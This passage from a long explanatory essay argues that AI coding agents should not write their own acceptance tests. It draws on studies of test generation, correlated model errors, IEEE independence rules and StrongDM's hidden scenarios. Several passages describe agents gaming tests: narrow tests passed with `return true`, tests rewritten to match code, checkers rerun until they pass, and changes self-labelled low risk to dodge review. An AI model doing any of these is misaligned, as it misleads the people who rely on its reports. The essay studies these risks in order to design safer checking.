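The model may arrive at this test by reading its finished code and copying the expected fee from what the code does. It may also write the test from the requirement, without looking at the code, and misread the requirement a second time. Hiding the code from the test writer prevents only the first mistake.

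Some faults are much less likely to carry over from the code to its tests. If the model understood the requirement but typed `>` by accident, a test based on a fresh reading of the requirement would expect 0 and catch the mistake.

### Tests written after the code

Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured how much the code influences the tests. They had five models write ten programs each for every Python task in HumanEval+, MBPP and BigCodeBench. They kept only programs that ran, gave at least one wrong output, and failed no more than half of the benchmark's own tests. If several faulty programs remained for a task, they chose the one that failed the fewest tests. This selection removed the faults that were easiest to catch, so tests would probably catch a larger share of ordinary faulty programs than in the figures below.

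The same models then wrote tests, some from the task description alone and some after the faulty code. A test suite counted as detecting a fault if at least one test failed on the faulty program and passed on the benchmark's correct one. Tests from the description alone detected about 25% of the faults, and tests written after the faulty code detected about 14%.

The table shows how many percentage points detection fell compared with tests written from the description alone. In the first column, the model received the description and the faulty code in a new conversation. In the second, it wrote the tests in the same conversation as the code, as a developer's coding assistant would.

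| Model | Description and code | Same conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.1 | 10.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 15.2 | 13.8 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 18.2 | 17.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | 12.9 | 13.6 |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 10.7 | 7.9 |

All ten differences are statistically significant. The second column averages 12.7 points, slightly more than the gap between 25% and 14%.

Removing the description and leaving only the code lowered detection by another 1.9 points on average, and the difference was not significant for any model. The models seem to have relied on the code even when they also had a description of what it should do.

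Konstantinou and colleagues tried three prompting methods that might have corrected this. The model either summarised the code before writing tests, reasoned step by step about the expected behaviour, or drafted tests and then answered questions designed to expose mistakes in them. It could see the code in all three methods, and each method's average fault detection was still 13 to 16 points lower than when the model wrote tests from the description alone.

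The tests written after the code were not fewer or less thorough by the usual measures. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 tests with the checking questions and 4,374 from the description alone, but the smaller set detected more faults. Line coverage, a weak measure of test strength, was above 95% in 31 of the 35 combinations of model and method.

The expected results are a more likely explanation. The researchers also counted how often a test used an input that made the faulty program misbehave, whether or not the test expected the right answer. Tests written from the description alone were often the least likely to use such an input, yet they detected the most faults. Many of the other tests must therefore have used a revealing input but expected the wrong result, like the shop's test at exactly 50.

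On MBPP, the researchers deliberately weakened the task descriptions in three ways. Tests generated from these vague descriptions alone still had fault detection rates 10.6 to 14.0 points higher than tests generated from the original descriptions and the code.

### Why faulty code misleads the test writer

A language model predicts each piece of text from the text before it, so faulty code in the prompt makes a matching test more likely. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) measured this effect by having three open models calculate the probability of tests that models from other developers had written. With DeepSeek-V3, one of the three, tests that enforced a bug were about 10% more probable per token (a word or part of a word) when the prompt contained the buggy code instead of the corrected code.

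Their main experiment used 233 real bugs from Java projects and 11 models. When the models wrote tests from the buggy code, 3.84% of the tests enforced the bug and 2.98% exposed it. When they worked from the corrected code, the figures were 0.46% and 8.51%. All four percentages are low because most tests in such a suite have nothing to do with the bug. In one example, a function for comparing text wrongly returned false when two equal texts were stored in different types of object. A model that read this function wrote a test that expected false.

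Models that wrote more bug-exposing tests when given corrected code also tended to write more bug-enforcing tests when given buggy code (r = 0.90), plausibly because they were better at working out what the code does. A more skilled model may therefore write more tests that enforce bugs, at least if it assumes the code is right.

In practice, nobody has the corrected code yet. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen instead had the model read the buggy code, describe what it was probably meant to do, and then write tests from that description without seeing the code. These tests exposed the bug in an average of 73 of 318 faulty methods, compared with 45 when the model worked from the code. Giving it both the description and the code raised the number only to 52. This approach is useful for old code with no written requirement, although the description can repeat the bug.

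Any model that reads faulty code can be misled by it, whether or not it wrote the code. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation* that models were less likely to be misled by their own incorrect code than by other incorrect code. A team that uses a second model to write tests should therefore still give it the requirement without the code.

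Writing the tests first has the same effect, as long as the tests don't change afterward. *TDD-Agent* (2026) describes an agent that writes tests, then the code, and then revises both when a test fails. Revising a bad test can fix it, but by then the agent has seen the code. Konstantinou and colleagues let models fix only tests that didn't compile, so their experiment doesn't measure what happens when a model also revises tests that fail.

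### How many faulty changes get through

Suppose a fraction $f$ of changes are faulty and the tests detect a fraction $d$ of those. If they never reject a correct change, the share of accepted changes that are faulty is

$$\frac{f(1-d)}{f(1-d) + (1-f)}.$$

For 1,000 changes, of which 200 are faulty:

| Faults detected | Faulty changes accepted | Share of accepted changes that are faulty |
|---|---|---|
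| None | 200 | 20.0% |
| 14% | 172 | 17.7% |
| 25% | 150 | 15.8% |
| 90% | 20 | 2.4% |

Writing the tests from the description keeps out 22 more faulty changes than writing them after the code. Raising the detection rate from 25% to 90% keeps out another 130. Writing the tests from the description is worthwhile because it takes almost no extra effort, but the strength of the suite matters much more. The 90% rate is assumed for a strong suite, and the rates for the two ways of writing tests come from faults chosen to be hard to find.

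Real suites also reject some correct changes. If the suite that detects 25% of faulty changes also rejects 10% of correct changes, the faulty share of accepted changes rises from 15.8% to 17.2%. If it rejects 25% of correct changes, the faulty share is 20%, the same as without the tests.

Such rejections are a real concern because model-written tests can expect the wrong results. In *How well LLM-based test generation techniques perform with newer LLM versions?* (2026), only 56% to 59% of the tests that models wrote for existing code passed when the models were prompted without any special technique. Alves, Rocha and colleagues (2025) found in *Quality Assessment of Python Tests Generated by Large Language Models* that failed assertions made up 64% of the errors in tests for HumanEval programs. In that study, GPT-4o's tests had fewer errors when it worked from text than when it worked from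 code, but Amazon Q's had more.

If a model misreads the requirement every time, a team can't reach 90% detection by asking it for more tests. Mutation testing may not reveal the problem either. For the function above, one standard mutant changes `total > 50` to `total >= 50`, which makes the program correct. The test at 50 kills this mutant because it expects the wrong result, and the mutation score goes up.

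*Better Understanding, Better Fixes?* (2026) reports both problems in AI-written bug fixes. Nine tests passed on the model's own fix but failed on the developers' fix, apparently because the model had made the same mistake in both the fix and the test. Another 13 were valid but too weak, since they passed on a fix that failed the developers' tests.

### Separate writers, same mistakes

A test's expected value is like the output of a second program for a single input. Experiments on separately written programs therefore give some idea of how often two readings of a requirement are both wrong on the same input.

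The best-known experiment predates language models. Engineers had proposed making critical systems more reliable by having separate teams write versions of the same program, running them all, and taking the majority result. This method, N-version programming, works best if the versions fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether they do.

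In Knight and Leveson's experiment, 27 students at two universities each wrote a program from the same specification to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. They were told not to discuss it with one another. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more and compared its results with those of a carefully checked reference program.

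The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with about 126 expected if they had failed independently. Eight programs failed together on two tests.

About half of the faults affected more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which can give a different answer when the arithmetic has limited precision. More than one forgot that three points can lie on a line in two different orders, giving an angle of either 0 or 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson had refined the specification after an earlier experiment and didn't think it caused the shared faults. They suggest that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone, or that testing removes the unusual mistakes and leaves the common ones.

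Differences in difficulty are enough to produce shared failures, even if the writers never influence each other. Let $\theta(x)$ be the chance that a randomly chosen writer's program fails on input $x$. Two separate programs both fail on that input with probability $\theta(x)^2$. Averaged over all inputs, this is

$$E[\theta^2] = (E[\theta])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta).$$

The first term on the right is the rate at which two programs would fail together if their failures were independent, and the second is positive whenever some inputs are harder than others. Suppose orders of exactly 50 make up 1% of all orders, half of all writers' programs get them wrong, and no program gets any other order wrong. A program then fails on 0.5% of orders on average. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together on 0.0025% of orders, but they do so on 0.25%, a hundred times as many.

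*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. It used the original specification, five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the first 200 tests, and 27 of those programs then made no errors in a million tests. The 48 programs had 429 joint failures, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently.

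Most of the shared failures came from one mistake in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle can contain them when they form a long, flat triangle. The mistake appeared in programs written in different languages and by different companies' agents, and some pairs of programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

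Majority voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. One very poor program, with 10,469 failures, accounts for more than half of the single-program average, and any two better programs can outvote it. Voting could not correct the circle mistake when two of the three programs had made it.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in a larger study, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, which covered a wider range of problems. They had 12 models write programs for 224 contest problems and discarded programs that failed three basic tests. About 66% of pairs of the remaining programs shared significantly more failures than chance would explain. On unusual inputs such as boundary values, the share was about 72%, but the researchers had roughly twice as many of those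 tests per problem, which makes a shared pattern easier to detect.

A majority vote among five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%. That is 44% of the improvement possible if the programs had failed independently. The figure was only 24% when all five programs came from one model. Changing the prompt made almost no difference, so a team that asks one model to "think differently" and write a second version is unlikely to get a very different reading of the task.

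Using a different model to write the tests helps, but perhaps only to a limited extent, because the two models may make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard with 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses. Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, and so did more accurate models, even when their designs differed.

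Nogueira and colleagues found the reverse for stronger models, whose failures overlapped less with those of other models. Kim and colleagues looked at which wrong answer a model chose, while Nogueira and colleagues looked at which tests its programs failed. Neither study included the strongest models of late 2026, so it isn't clear which pattern applies to them.

Studies in other fields also report strong overlap in models' errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three models, and cites values of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. Legal questions and forecasts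 differ a lot from code, so these figures support the general pattern but are weak evidence of how often two models would misread a software requirement.

*Where Do LLMs Still Struggle?* (2025) examines 114 coding tasks that models consistently failed. Recurring causes included mistaking the task for a different problem and mishandling unusual inputs. Some task descriptions were very ambiguous, and requirements like these should be clarified before anyone writes code or tests.

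### Using generated tests to choose a program

Tests from the same model can still be useful. *CodeT* (2022) has one model write many candidate programs for a problem and, separately, many tests from the same description. *Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning* (2026) explains that CodeT then runs every program on every test and groups the programs that pass exactly the same tests. It ranks the groups by how well their programs do on the tests and how many programs they contain, then takes its answer from the top group.

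In Huang and colleagues' AgentCoder, one agent writes the code and another, the test designer, writes tests from the task description without seeing the code. The code then has to pass those tests, and failures guide corrections. This prevents the designer from copying the code's mistakes, but the designer could still misread the description in the same way as the coding agent.

To help choose a program, tests only have to favour correct programs over wrong ones. Suppose 30% of a model's attempts at a task are correct, and its tests reject 80% of the wrong attempts and none of the correct ones. Picking any attempt at random gives a correct program 30% of the time. Picking one that passes gives a correct program 68% of the time, since

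$$\frac{0.3}{0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.2} \approx 0.68.$$

Using the tests to choose a program more than doubled the success rate compared with choosing at random, so the tests are useful to a developer who wants the best available draft. But nearly one chosen program in three is still wrong. Someone deciding whether to release the program needs to know that error rate, which can't be calculated from the improvement alone.

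Tests can help choose between candidate programs even if some of their expected values are wrong. If correct programs pass a typical test 80% of the time and wrong ones pass it 40% of the time, ranking programs by the number of tests they pass will usually put the correct ones first. But requiring programs to pass every test would reject most of the correct ones.

Choosing a program by its agreement with tests works well when the model usually interprets the requirement correctly. Suppose the shop's model writes ten programs and ten tests for a non-member's order of 50. If seven of the programs and seven of the tests interpret "50 or more" correctly, they agree with each other, and CodeT's method picks a correct program. If seven of each misinterpret the phrase, the wrong programs agree with the wrong tests, and the method picks a wrong program even though three correct ones were available.

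Now suppose each of the model's attempts has a 70% chance of being correct for four requirements in five, and a 30% chance for the fifth. A single attempt is correct 62% of the time on average (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3). Choosing by agreement raises this to 80%, but it lowers the chance of a correct program for the fifth requirement from 30% to zero. The developer can't identify these failures from the test results, because the wrong program has as much agreement behind it as a correct one would.

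The same weakness affects methods that use agreement to filter tests. *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) runs generated tests on generated programs and uses the results to identify and discard invalid tests. If most programs charge 5 for an order of exactly 50, a test that correctly expects 0 looks faulty, and the filter may remove the only evidence of the mistake.

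## Why self-written acceptance tests are a conflict of interest

Perfect understanding of the requirements would prevent shared misreadings, but code writers would still have a reason to leave out tests that their code would fail. Suppose the shop's free-shipping threshold applies to the total before any discount. The person or agent writing the shipping function knows this, and knows that the code wrongly charges for shipping when a discount takes an order from 55 to 45. The job ends as soon as the tests pass. A test of that order would fail and the code would need fixing, while tests of totals of 60 and 20 would pass, so the writer includes only those two tests.

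Both expected fees are right. The suite is weak because somebody who gains from a pass chose what to test. The general argument against self-written acceptance tests goes like this:

1. An acceptance test is useful only if it can reject a bad change.
2. The code writer's task, reward or stopping rule favours acceptance.
3. Whoever writes the test decides what can cause a rejection.
4. A pass therefore carries less weight if the code writer wrote the test than if somebody with nothing to gain wrote it.

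Passing self-written acceptance tests can be weaker evidence that a change is correct, even when the code writer is honest. Suppose 80% of changes are correct, and the rest have a fault that only a boundary test exposes. If a disinterested checker thinks of the boundary half the time, a change that passes is correct with probability 0.8/(0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5), or about 89%. If a code writer who is keen to finish thinks of it one time in ten, the probability is 0.8/(0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9), or about 82%, although every test in both suites is valid.

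A conflict of interest also needs a different remedy from a shared misreading. Having a new instance of the same model write the tests avoids the conflict if that instance gains nothing from acceptance, but it may misread the requirement in the same way. Another company's model may read the requirement correctly, but there is still a conflict if that company is paid for each accepted change.

### Does it matter who wrote a test?

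No team knows exactly which wrong programs a test suite rejects when the program is large, and a mutation score can miss a whole forgotten requirement. Knowing who wrote the suite gives the team evidence about the part of its strength that nobody has measured. If the team knew exactly what the suite rejects, it would learn nothing more from knowing the author, because a test does the same thing whoever wrote it. Authorship therefore matters less when someone other than the code writer has measured the suite carefully.

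The code writer also often lacks full control over which programs are rejected. Adding self-written tests to an independent suite can't let through a program that the independent suite would have rejected, because an extra test can only reject more programs. The harm comes when self-written tests replace independent ones, or when a reviewer sees 300 new tests and reads the code less carefully.

An acceptance test exists to reject bad products, even though teams hope to pass it. In the University of Auckland's *Myers’ testing principles* (2015), a lecturer argues that a team shouldn't submit a product for its final test unless it is confident of passing. That advice is sensible and consistent with the test's purpose, because a test that nearly every product passes is still informative if a bad product would fail it.

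### Does a model have an interest?

When an AI model writes the code, the most disputable premise is that the writer favours acceptance. A programmer may want to finish work for the day, but it is unclear whether a model wants anything.

One reply is that selecting changes by whether they pass their own tests favors weak tests, even if the model doesn't want anything. Suppose an agent produces 100 changes, each with its own test suite, and half of the changes are wrong. For correct and wrong changes alike, half of the suites are weak and accept everything, while the other half are strong and reject only wrong changes. All 50 changes with weak suites pass, along with the 25 correct changes that have strong suites. Two thirds of the passing changes therefore have weak suites, including all 25 wrong ones. If training rewarded the model for passing, it would reward weak suites every time and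 strong ones only half the time.

The reply works only if passing self-written tests counts towards the reward or ends the task. Many training tasks come with their own tests, so a model gains nothing there by writing lenient ones. A developer could also reward a model for each fault its tests catch, which would push it to write stricter tests. It is an empirical question whether a model trained to pass other people's tests also learns to write lenient tests of its own.

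In the experiment by Konstantinou and colleagues described in the last section, models wrote worse tests when they saw faulty code, but they did no worse in the conversation where they had written the code than in a new one. This suggests that authorship alone adds little. However, nothing in the experiment depended on the tests passing, so it didn't create a conflict of interest.

A better experiment would have a model write tests for the same requirement and code under two conditions. In one, the model's task would end when its tests passed. In the other, the tests would go to someone else, and their result wouldn't affect the model's task. If the tests caught equally many faults in both conditions, that would count against the premise for that model. If they caught fewer when a pass ended the task, there would be a conflict of interest regardless of what the model wants.

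A team can take precautions before it has the result, just as a judge who owns shares in a company steps aside from its case without proof that the shares would change the verdict.

### Why programmers test their own code anyway

The usual source for the rule is Myers, who writes in *The Art of Software Testing* that programmers should avoid testing their own programs. Myers gives several reasons. Programmers know what the code is supposed to do, so they may not notice when it does something else. After building a program, they find it hard to try to break it. They may avoid finding errors because they fear how a supervisor or client will react. They may carry a misunderstanding of the specification into their tests.

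Some of these reasons apply to people more than to models. A model can easily be told to break the code in a new session, and fear of a supervisor is a poor explanation of anything a model does. The reason that carries over best is Myers's argument for a related rule, that an organisation shouldn't test its own programs. Organisations mostly judge project managers on deadlines and costs, because those are easier to measure than reliability. Likewise, it is easier to count the tasks an agent has finished than the faults it has left behind.

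Nearly all programmers test their own code, and for good reasons. According to The Register's *Rules of Thumb (sometimes) considered harmful* (2005), if they don't, the quality assurance team receives programs that barely work and spends its time on silly mistakes, and the schedule runs out before anyone finds the complicated ones. Myers says testing works better if somebody else does it, though he doesn't say self-testing is impossible. He also thinks the original programmer is the best person to correct known errors.

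Test-driven development goes further and makes self-testing part of writing the code. The programmer writes a small test, watches it fail, writes enough code to pass it, and cleans up the code. Since the test comes first, the programmer can't copy its expected result from the finished code. But the same person still decides which tests to write and when to stop, so writing tests first doesn't remove the conflict of interest.

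These practices and Myers's rule are compatible because tests can serve two purposes. Code writers use tests while building to check that the code does what they intended, and other people use tests at release to decide whether to rely on it. Code writers have good reason to want good tests while building, since misleading ones waste their own time. The conflict arises when passing the same tests also determines whether the work is accepted. The guidance in *Independent Testing* divides the work in a similar way, with developers taking part in testing, especially of small parts, and independent testers handling some of the other levels.

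A test that an agent writes to catch its own mistakes, such as one for an order of exactly 50, can join the release suite once somebody else has checked its expected fee against the requirement. That person also has to ask which tests are missing, because approving the existing tests would never reveal the lack of a test for the discounted order of 55.

Programmers who release their own code often have another reason to be careful, because they will have to fix it if it later fails. An agent's session has usually ended by then. Human self-testing may therefore work better than the conflict of interest alone would suggest, so its record is a poor guide to how well agents will test their own code.

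### Three kinds of independence

Engineers who build critical systems have turned this concern into formal rules. IEEE, a professional body for engineers, publishes a standard numbered 1012 on verification and validation, which means checking that software meets its requirements and serves its intended purpose. An annex to the 2004 edition, from IEEE (2005), defines three kinds of independence:

| Kind | What it requires | What it guards against |
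|---|---|---|
| Technical | Checkers who didn't develop the software, and who form their own understanding of the problem and use their own test tools | Errors that people close to the work overlook, and faulty shared tools that hide errors |
| Managerial | A separate organisation that chooses what to test, how and when, and reports its findings without the developers' approval | Developers steering the check away from weak spots or suppressing bad results |
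| Financial | A budget outside the developers' control | Developers ending the check early by diverting its money |

The annex is guidance, and IEEE (2025) has since published a newer edition of the standard. Technical independence mainly addresses shared errors, while managerial and financial independence address conflicts of interest. An organisation can have some kinds of independence without the others. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993) describes a safety office at NASA's Johnson Space Center that reported to the center's director instead of the Shuttle program. The office was managerially independent but not financially independent, because part of its money for checking software came from the Shuttle program.

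The Air Force told the National Research Council that the further a checking team was from the developers' daily work, the longer its findings took to reach them. Because of this delay, standards bodies and agencies match the degree of independence they require to the damage a failure would do. According to NASA's *Software Independent Verification and Validation*, the agency requires independent checks on its largest and riskiest projects, including all human space flight, and funds and manages them separately from the project. NASA also warns that reducing these checks can introduce conflicts of interest.

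DO-178C, a set of guidelines for aircraft software, applies the same principle in finer steps. It assigns software a level from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where a failure has no effect on safety. Independence means someone other than an item's author verifies it, so the verifier can be a colleague. Rapita Systems counts 33 objectives that require independence at Level A, 21 at B, 8 at C, 5 at D and none at E. Other counts are slightly lower but follow the same pattern. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) accepts DO-178C as one way, but not the only way, to comply with US aviation rules.

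A 2018 FAA report reconstructed the reasoning behind DO-178C as a set of explicit arguments. The central argument that the software is acceptably safe is the same at Levels A and B. All the additional objectives at Level A, including those for independence, concern how much confidence the evidence deserves. The argument about self-written tests is closely similar, because it also concerns how much confidence a passing result deserves. But the report also found that the experts who wrote DO-178C agreed on nearly all its objectives and very little on the reasons for them, or for assigning them to particular levels. DO-178C therefore shows what careful engineers consider prudent, but not how many faults independence prevents.

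### The agent, the orchestration and the company

When one agent writes both the code and the acceptance tests, the check has none of the three kinds of independence. Having a second agent write the tests, with its own context and reading of the requirement, provides some technical independence. The rule about separate tools also applies to the stand-ins that agents often write for outside services so that tests can run without them. If the code writer builds the stand-in for the shop's payment service, the stand-in may accept a request that the real service would refuse, and then even an independent agent's tests would pass. IEEE allows developers and checkers to share tools where separate ones would cost too much, but the checkers should first test the shared tools for errors that could hide faults.

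Managerial and financial independence depend on the orchestration, the software that starts the agents, gives them instructions and decides when they stop. A code-writing agent can often start a checking agent. If it also writes the checker's instructions, chooses which files the checker receives and passes on the result, the checker has little managerial independence, however capable it is. If the two agents share an allowance of time or computing, the code-writing agent can use most of it and leave little for the check, which is a failure of financial independence.

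A code writer who can rerun the checker can get a wrong change accepted even if the checker's instructions are good. Suppose a checker rejects a particular wrong change 80% of the time, and its errors are independent between runs. If the code writer can run it up to five times and keep the first pass, the change gets through with probability $1 - 0.8^5$, or about 67%, instead of 20%. A fixed rule in the orchestration can prevent this by starting one check on every finished change and sending the result to the code writer and the person who decides at the same time. IEEE also recommends simultaneous reporting for human teams.

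The code writer also shouldn't decide how much checking its change needs. Under DO-178C, a separate safety assessment sets the software's level, which determines how much verification is required. An agent that can label its own change "low risk" could avoid an independent check without influencing the checker.

At the third level, one company may sell both the code writer and the checker, as Anthropic did with the models that wrote and reviewed Bun's port. The National Research Council describes a similar arrangement, in which a contractor's own staff check its software under separate managers. These staff know the system well and can start quickly, but they share the company's culture and its pressure to make a profit. A company that sells a code-writing model has some reason not to sell a checker that makes the model look bad. It also has reasons to sell a strict one, since customers may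 leave if faults get through, and thorough checks can earn more if the company charges by usage. Without a direct comparison, it is unclear which incentive is stronger.

In the arrangement that IEEE calls classical, the customer hires the checker separately, gives it its own budget and receives its findings directly. IEEE associates this arrangement with systems whose failure could kill people or cause very large losses. It would probably be excessive for code that handles a shop's shipping fees.

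### StrongDM's hidden scenarios

StrongDM, which sells security software, has tried to do without human code review. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026), by the company's chief technology officer, describes a three-person team whose rules forbid people to write or review code. Early on, the agents found that `return true` could pass narrow tests. McCarthy also notes that an agent can rewrite a test to match the code if both are in the same place.

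To solve this, the team wrote scenarios that describe how a user would work with the software from start to finish, and often stored them where the coding agents couldn't see them. The scenarios run against replicas of services such as Slack and Okta, which handles logins, and a language model judges the results. Instead of requiring every scenario to pass, the team estimates the share of all observed runs that would probably satisfy the user, which it calls "satisfaction". Willison (2026), in *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software*, compares the hidden scenarios to aggressive testing by an outside quality assurance team.

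Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* objects that it is circular for the same class of technology to write the code and judge it. The essay combines two problems. If the builder and the judge have the same blind spots, they will share errors, and hiding the test scenarios from the builder can't fix that. The essay also argues that the agents aim to score well rather than to serve users, which is closer to a conflict of interest. Hiding the scenarios helps with this second problem, because the agent writing the code no longer controls what can cause a rejection.

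Even a judge with no conflict of interest can produce a misleading score. Suppose it approves every good run and half of the bad ones. If 80% of the runs are good, the reported satisfaction is 80% plus half of the remaining 20%, or 90%. The team could estimate this error by having people judge a random sample of the runs.

Coding agents also built the replicas, which raises the question of shared tools again. According to Willison, one of the engineers said the team aimed for full compatibility with the services' widely used public client libraries. Other people wrote those libraries, so they are a partly independent check on the replicas, though they can't reveal every difference from the real services.

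People may have more influence over StrongDM's standard than the essay suggests. The essay says that no human wrote the test that validated a given output, but also that people curate the scenarios. StrongDM says that humans define what the system should do and which scenarios it has to handle. If people choose those scenarios carefully, they provide the part of the check that matters most given the agent's conflict of interest.

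StrongDM still has a conflict of interest because it sets the scenarios and decides what score is high enough for software it sells. According to the essay, no industry standard defines a sufficient satisfaction score, and no standard purchasing checklist covers whether the coding and testing agents share blind spots. Customers who learn the score therefore have little to compare it with. Figures for faults that users found later would be better evidence of whether the method works, but McCarthy gives none.

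### Who writes the specification

Independent tests are only as good as the specification they are based on. DO-178C takes its system requirements from outside its own process. The FAA's report warns that if those requirements are bad, following DO-178C may produce a correct implementation of them. It adds that DO-178C alone would serve software developers poorly if they write their own requirements.

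AI agents now often draft the specification before writing the code, which gives them a reason to draft something easy to satisfy. For example, "The checkout handles discounts appropriately" gives an independent checker almost nothing to test. A precise specification can also be wrong. Suppose a shop's owner asks for "free shipping for good customers", meaning customers who have ordered before, and the agent writes "orders of 50 or more ship free". A separate company with its own budget and a different model could test the code thoroughly against that sentence and find no fault.

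Bringing in an outsider doesn't solve this problem and may make it worse. The Auckland lecturer asks how likely an objective third party is to know what the stakeholder wants, and whether Myers's advice suits only programs that already have a good specification. Under NASA's *Independent Verification and Validation Technical Framework* (2023), the acquirer, who in the shop is the owner, both specifies the requirements and accepts the resulting software.

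The owner can still let an agent do the drafting, but should make the important decisions. Signing off on a ten-page draft is a weak way to make them, because it is easy to approve a sentence that sounds reasonable. Answering a short list of concrete questions works better, such as whether a new customer who spends 80 should pay for shipping. If the owner says yes but the agent's draft gives that customer free shipping, the owner has found the mistake before anyone writes code. The answer can also go into the acceptance tests as an expected result that the code writer didn't choose.

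## Separating the checker from the code writer

Once the shop's owner has decided who gets free shipping, one agent can write the function and another can check it. How much the second agent adds depends on what it receives, when it starts and who controls it. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) proposes a detailed arrangement and tests parts of it in an experiment.

### The parts of a separated check

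In Sion and April's design, the checker writes its first tests before the code exists, using only the specification and the names of the functions. This prevents it from copying expected results from faulty code, the problem that weakened the tests in the experiment by Konstantinou and colleagues. The checker reads the code only after finishing these tests, and may then add more. For the shop, it might first write a test with an order of exactly 50. If it then finds that the code stores totals in cents, it could add a test with an order of 49.99.

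Freezing the first tests stops anyone from changing an expected fee to match the code, and withholding them keeps the code writer from tailoring the code to them. *Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)* (2026) describes a simple way to do both. The agent writes code in a container (an isolated environment) that never connects to the storage holding the hidden tests. The agent can read the visible tests but not change them, and a separate container runs the hidden tests after the agent has finished.

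Withholding acceptance tests may also affect how much a code writer tests its own work. In the data table experiment by Ma and colleagues, Claude wrote 10 or 11 test files in each of the three runs without access to the acceptance tests, and none in the six runs with access.

A checker with a fresh context doesn't receive the code writer's conversation, reasoning or tests. If the code writer has noted that "free shipping starts above 50", a checker that reads the note may adopt the same mistake. Bun's reviewers worked without the writer's reasoning. *Meta-Engineering Harnesses for AI-Native Software Production* (2026) describes a system that also gives the two agents separate instructions and job queues, but notes that this doesn't make them formally independent, because both models may have the same blind spots. Using a different model for the checker is meant to reduce that overlap.

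The code writer also shouldn't be able to start, configure or stop the checker. Sion and April adapt this rule from the IEEE standard's managerial independence, and add that the checker's reward shouldn't depend on the change being accepted.

When a test fails, the checker returns a counterexample. For the shop, it might report that a non-member with a total of 50 was charged a fee of 5 when the requirement sets it at 0. It doesn't return the test's code or fix the function. Sion and April argue that a checker that makes repairs becomes a second code writer, with the same interest in getting the code accepted.

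Repairs can also damage correct code. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one model wrote solutions to 116 programming problems, and another reviewed them and could rewrite them, without running any code. Claude Opus 4.7's drafts were correct 91.4% of the time. After GPT-5.5 reviewed them, 82.8% were correct, because it fixed 3 wrong programs and broke 13 correct ones. A counterexample can cause this harm only if it is wrong and the code writer acts on it.

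Finally, a person approves the criteria and settles disputes. Sion and April suggest a "Verification Contract", which lists what the team has to demonstrate for each requirement and what evidence will count. In one of their examples, the requirement is that users can read only their own documents. The contract states that no request by one user may return another's document, including through search or export, and it requires tests that kill every mutant of the access checks. It also lists questions that the specification leaves open. At release, the person receives a report on which requirements the checker has verified, found violated or been unable to test.

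### Sion and April's experiment

The experiment tested the checkers but not the contracts or reports. Sion and April used three small Python services, each with a specification of ten requirements, a correct reference program, visible tests and held-out tests. They wrote the first service, and two AI models with no other role in the study wrote the others. The services had 46 planted faults in total. Each was a small edit that made the reference program fail the held-out tests but still pass the visible ones.

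Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote a program and tests for it five times for each service, for a total of 15 runs. Checkers in fresh contexts then wrote tests, and Sion and April measured how many planted faults each set of tests detected. They ignored any test that failed on the reference program, so a checker couldn't score well by rejecting correct behaviour.

| Who wrote the tests | Documents and payments | Room booking | Equipment loans | Average | Extra tokens per run |
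|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code writer | 77.1% | 84.7% | 93.3% | 85.1% | none |
| Same model, from the specification | 84.3% | 94.1% | 93.3% | 90.6% | 67,000 |
| Same model, from the specification and code | 91.4% | 96.5% | 93.3% | 93.7% | 76,000 |
| Same model, specification first, then code | 92.9% | 100% | 93.3% | 95.4% | 126,000 |
| GPT-5.5, specification first, then code | 72.9% | 91.8% | 90.7% | 85.1% | 70,000 |

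The first of Sion and April's two preregistered hypotheses was that a same-model checker working in both phases would detect more faults than the code writer's tests. The checker detected 11 of the 46 faults more often than those tests did and 1 less often, with 34 ties. If the two sets of tests were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 0.6% of the time (p = 0.006). On the two services that other models wrote, the split was 7 to 0 in the checker's favor, but all seven faults were in the booking service.

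The difference came mostly from faults in interactions that the code writer had handled correctly but not tested. For example, a payment request carries a key so that a retry doesn't charge the customer twice. The specification ties this key to the user, but one planted fault tied it to the login session. Another fault made the same change to the markers that the service uses to page through a list. Over five runs, the code writer's tests never caught either fault, while the two-phase checker caught them in 6 of 10 cases.

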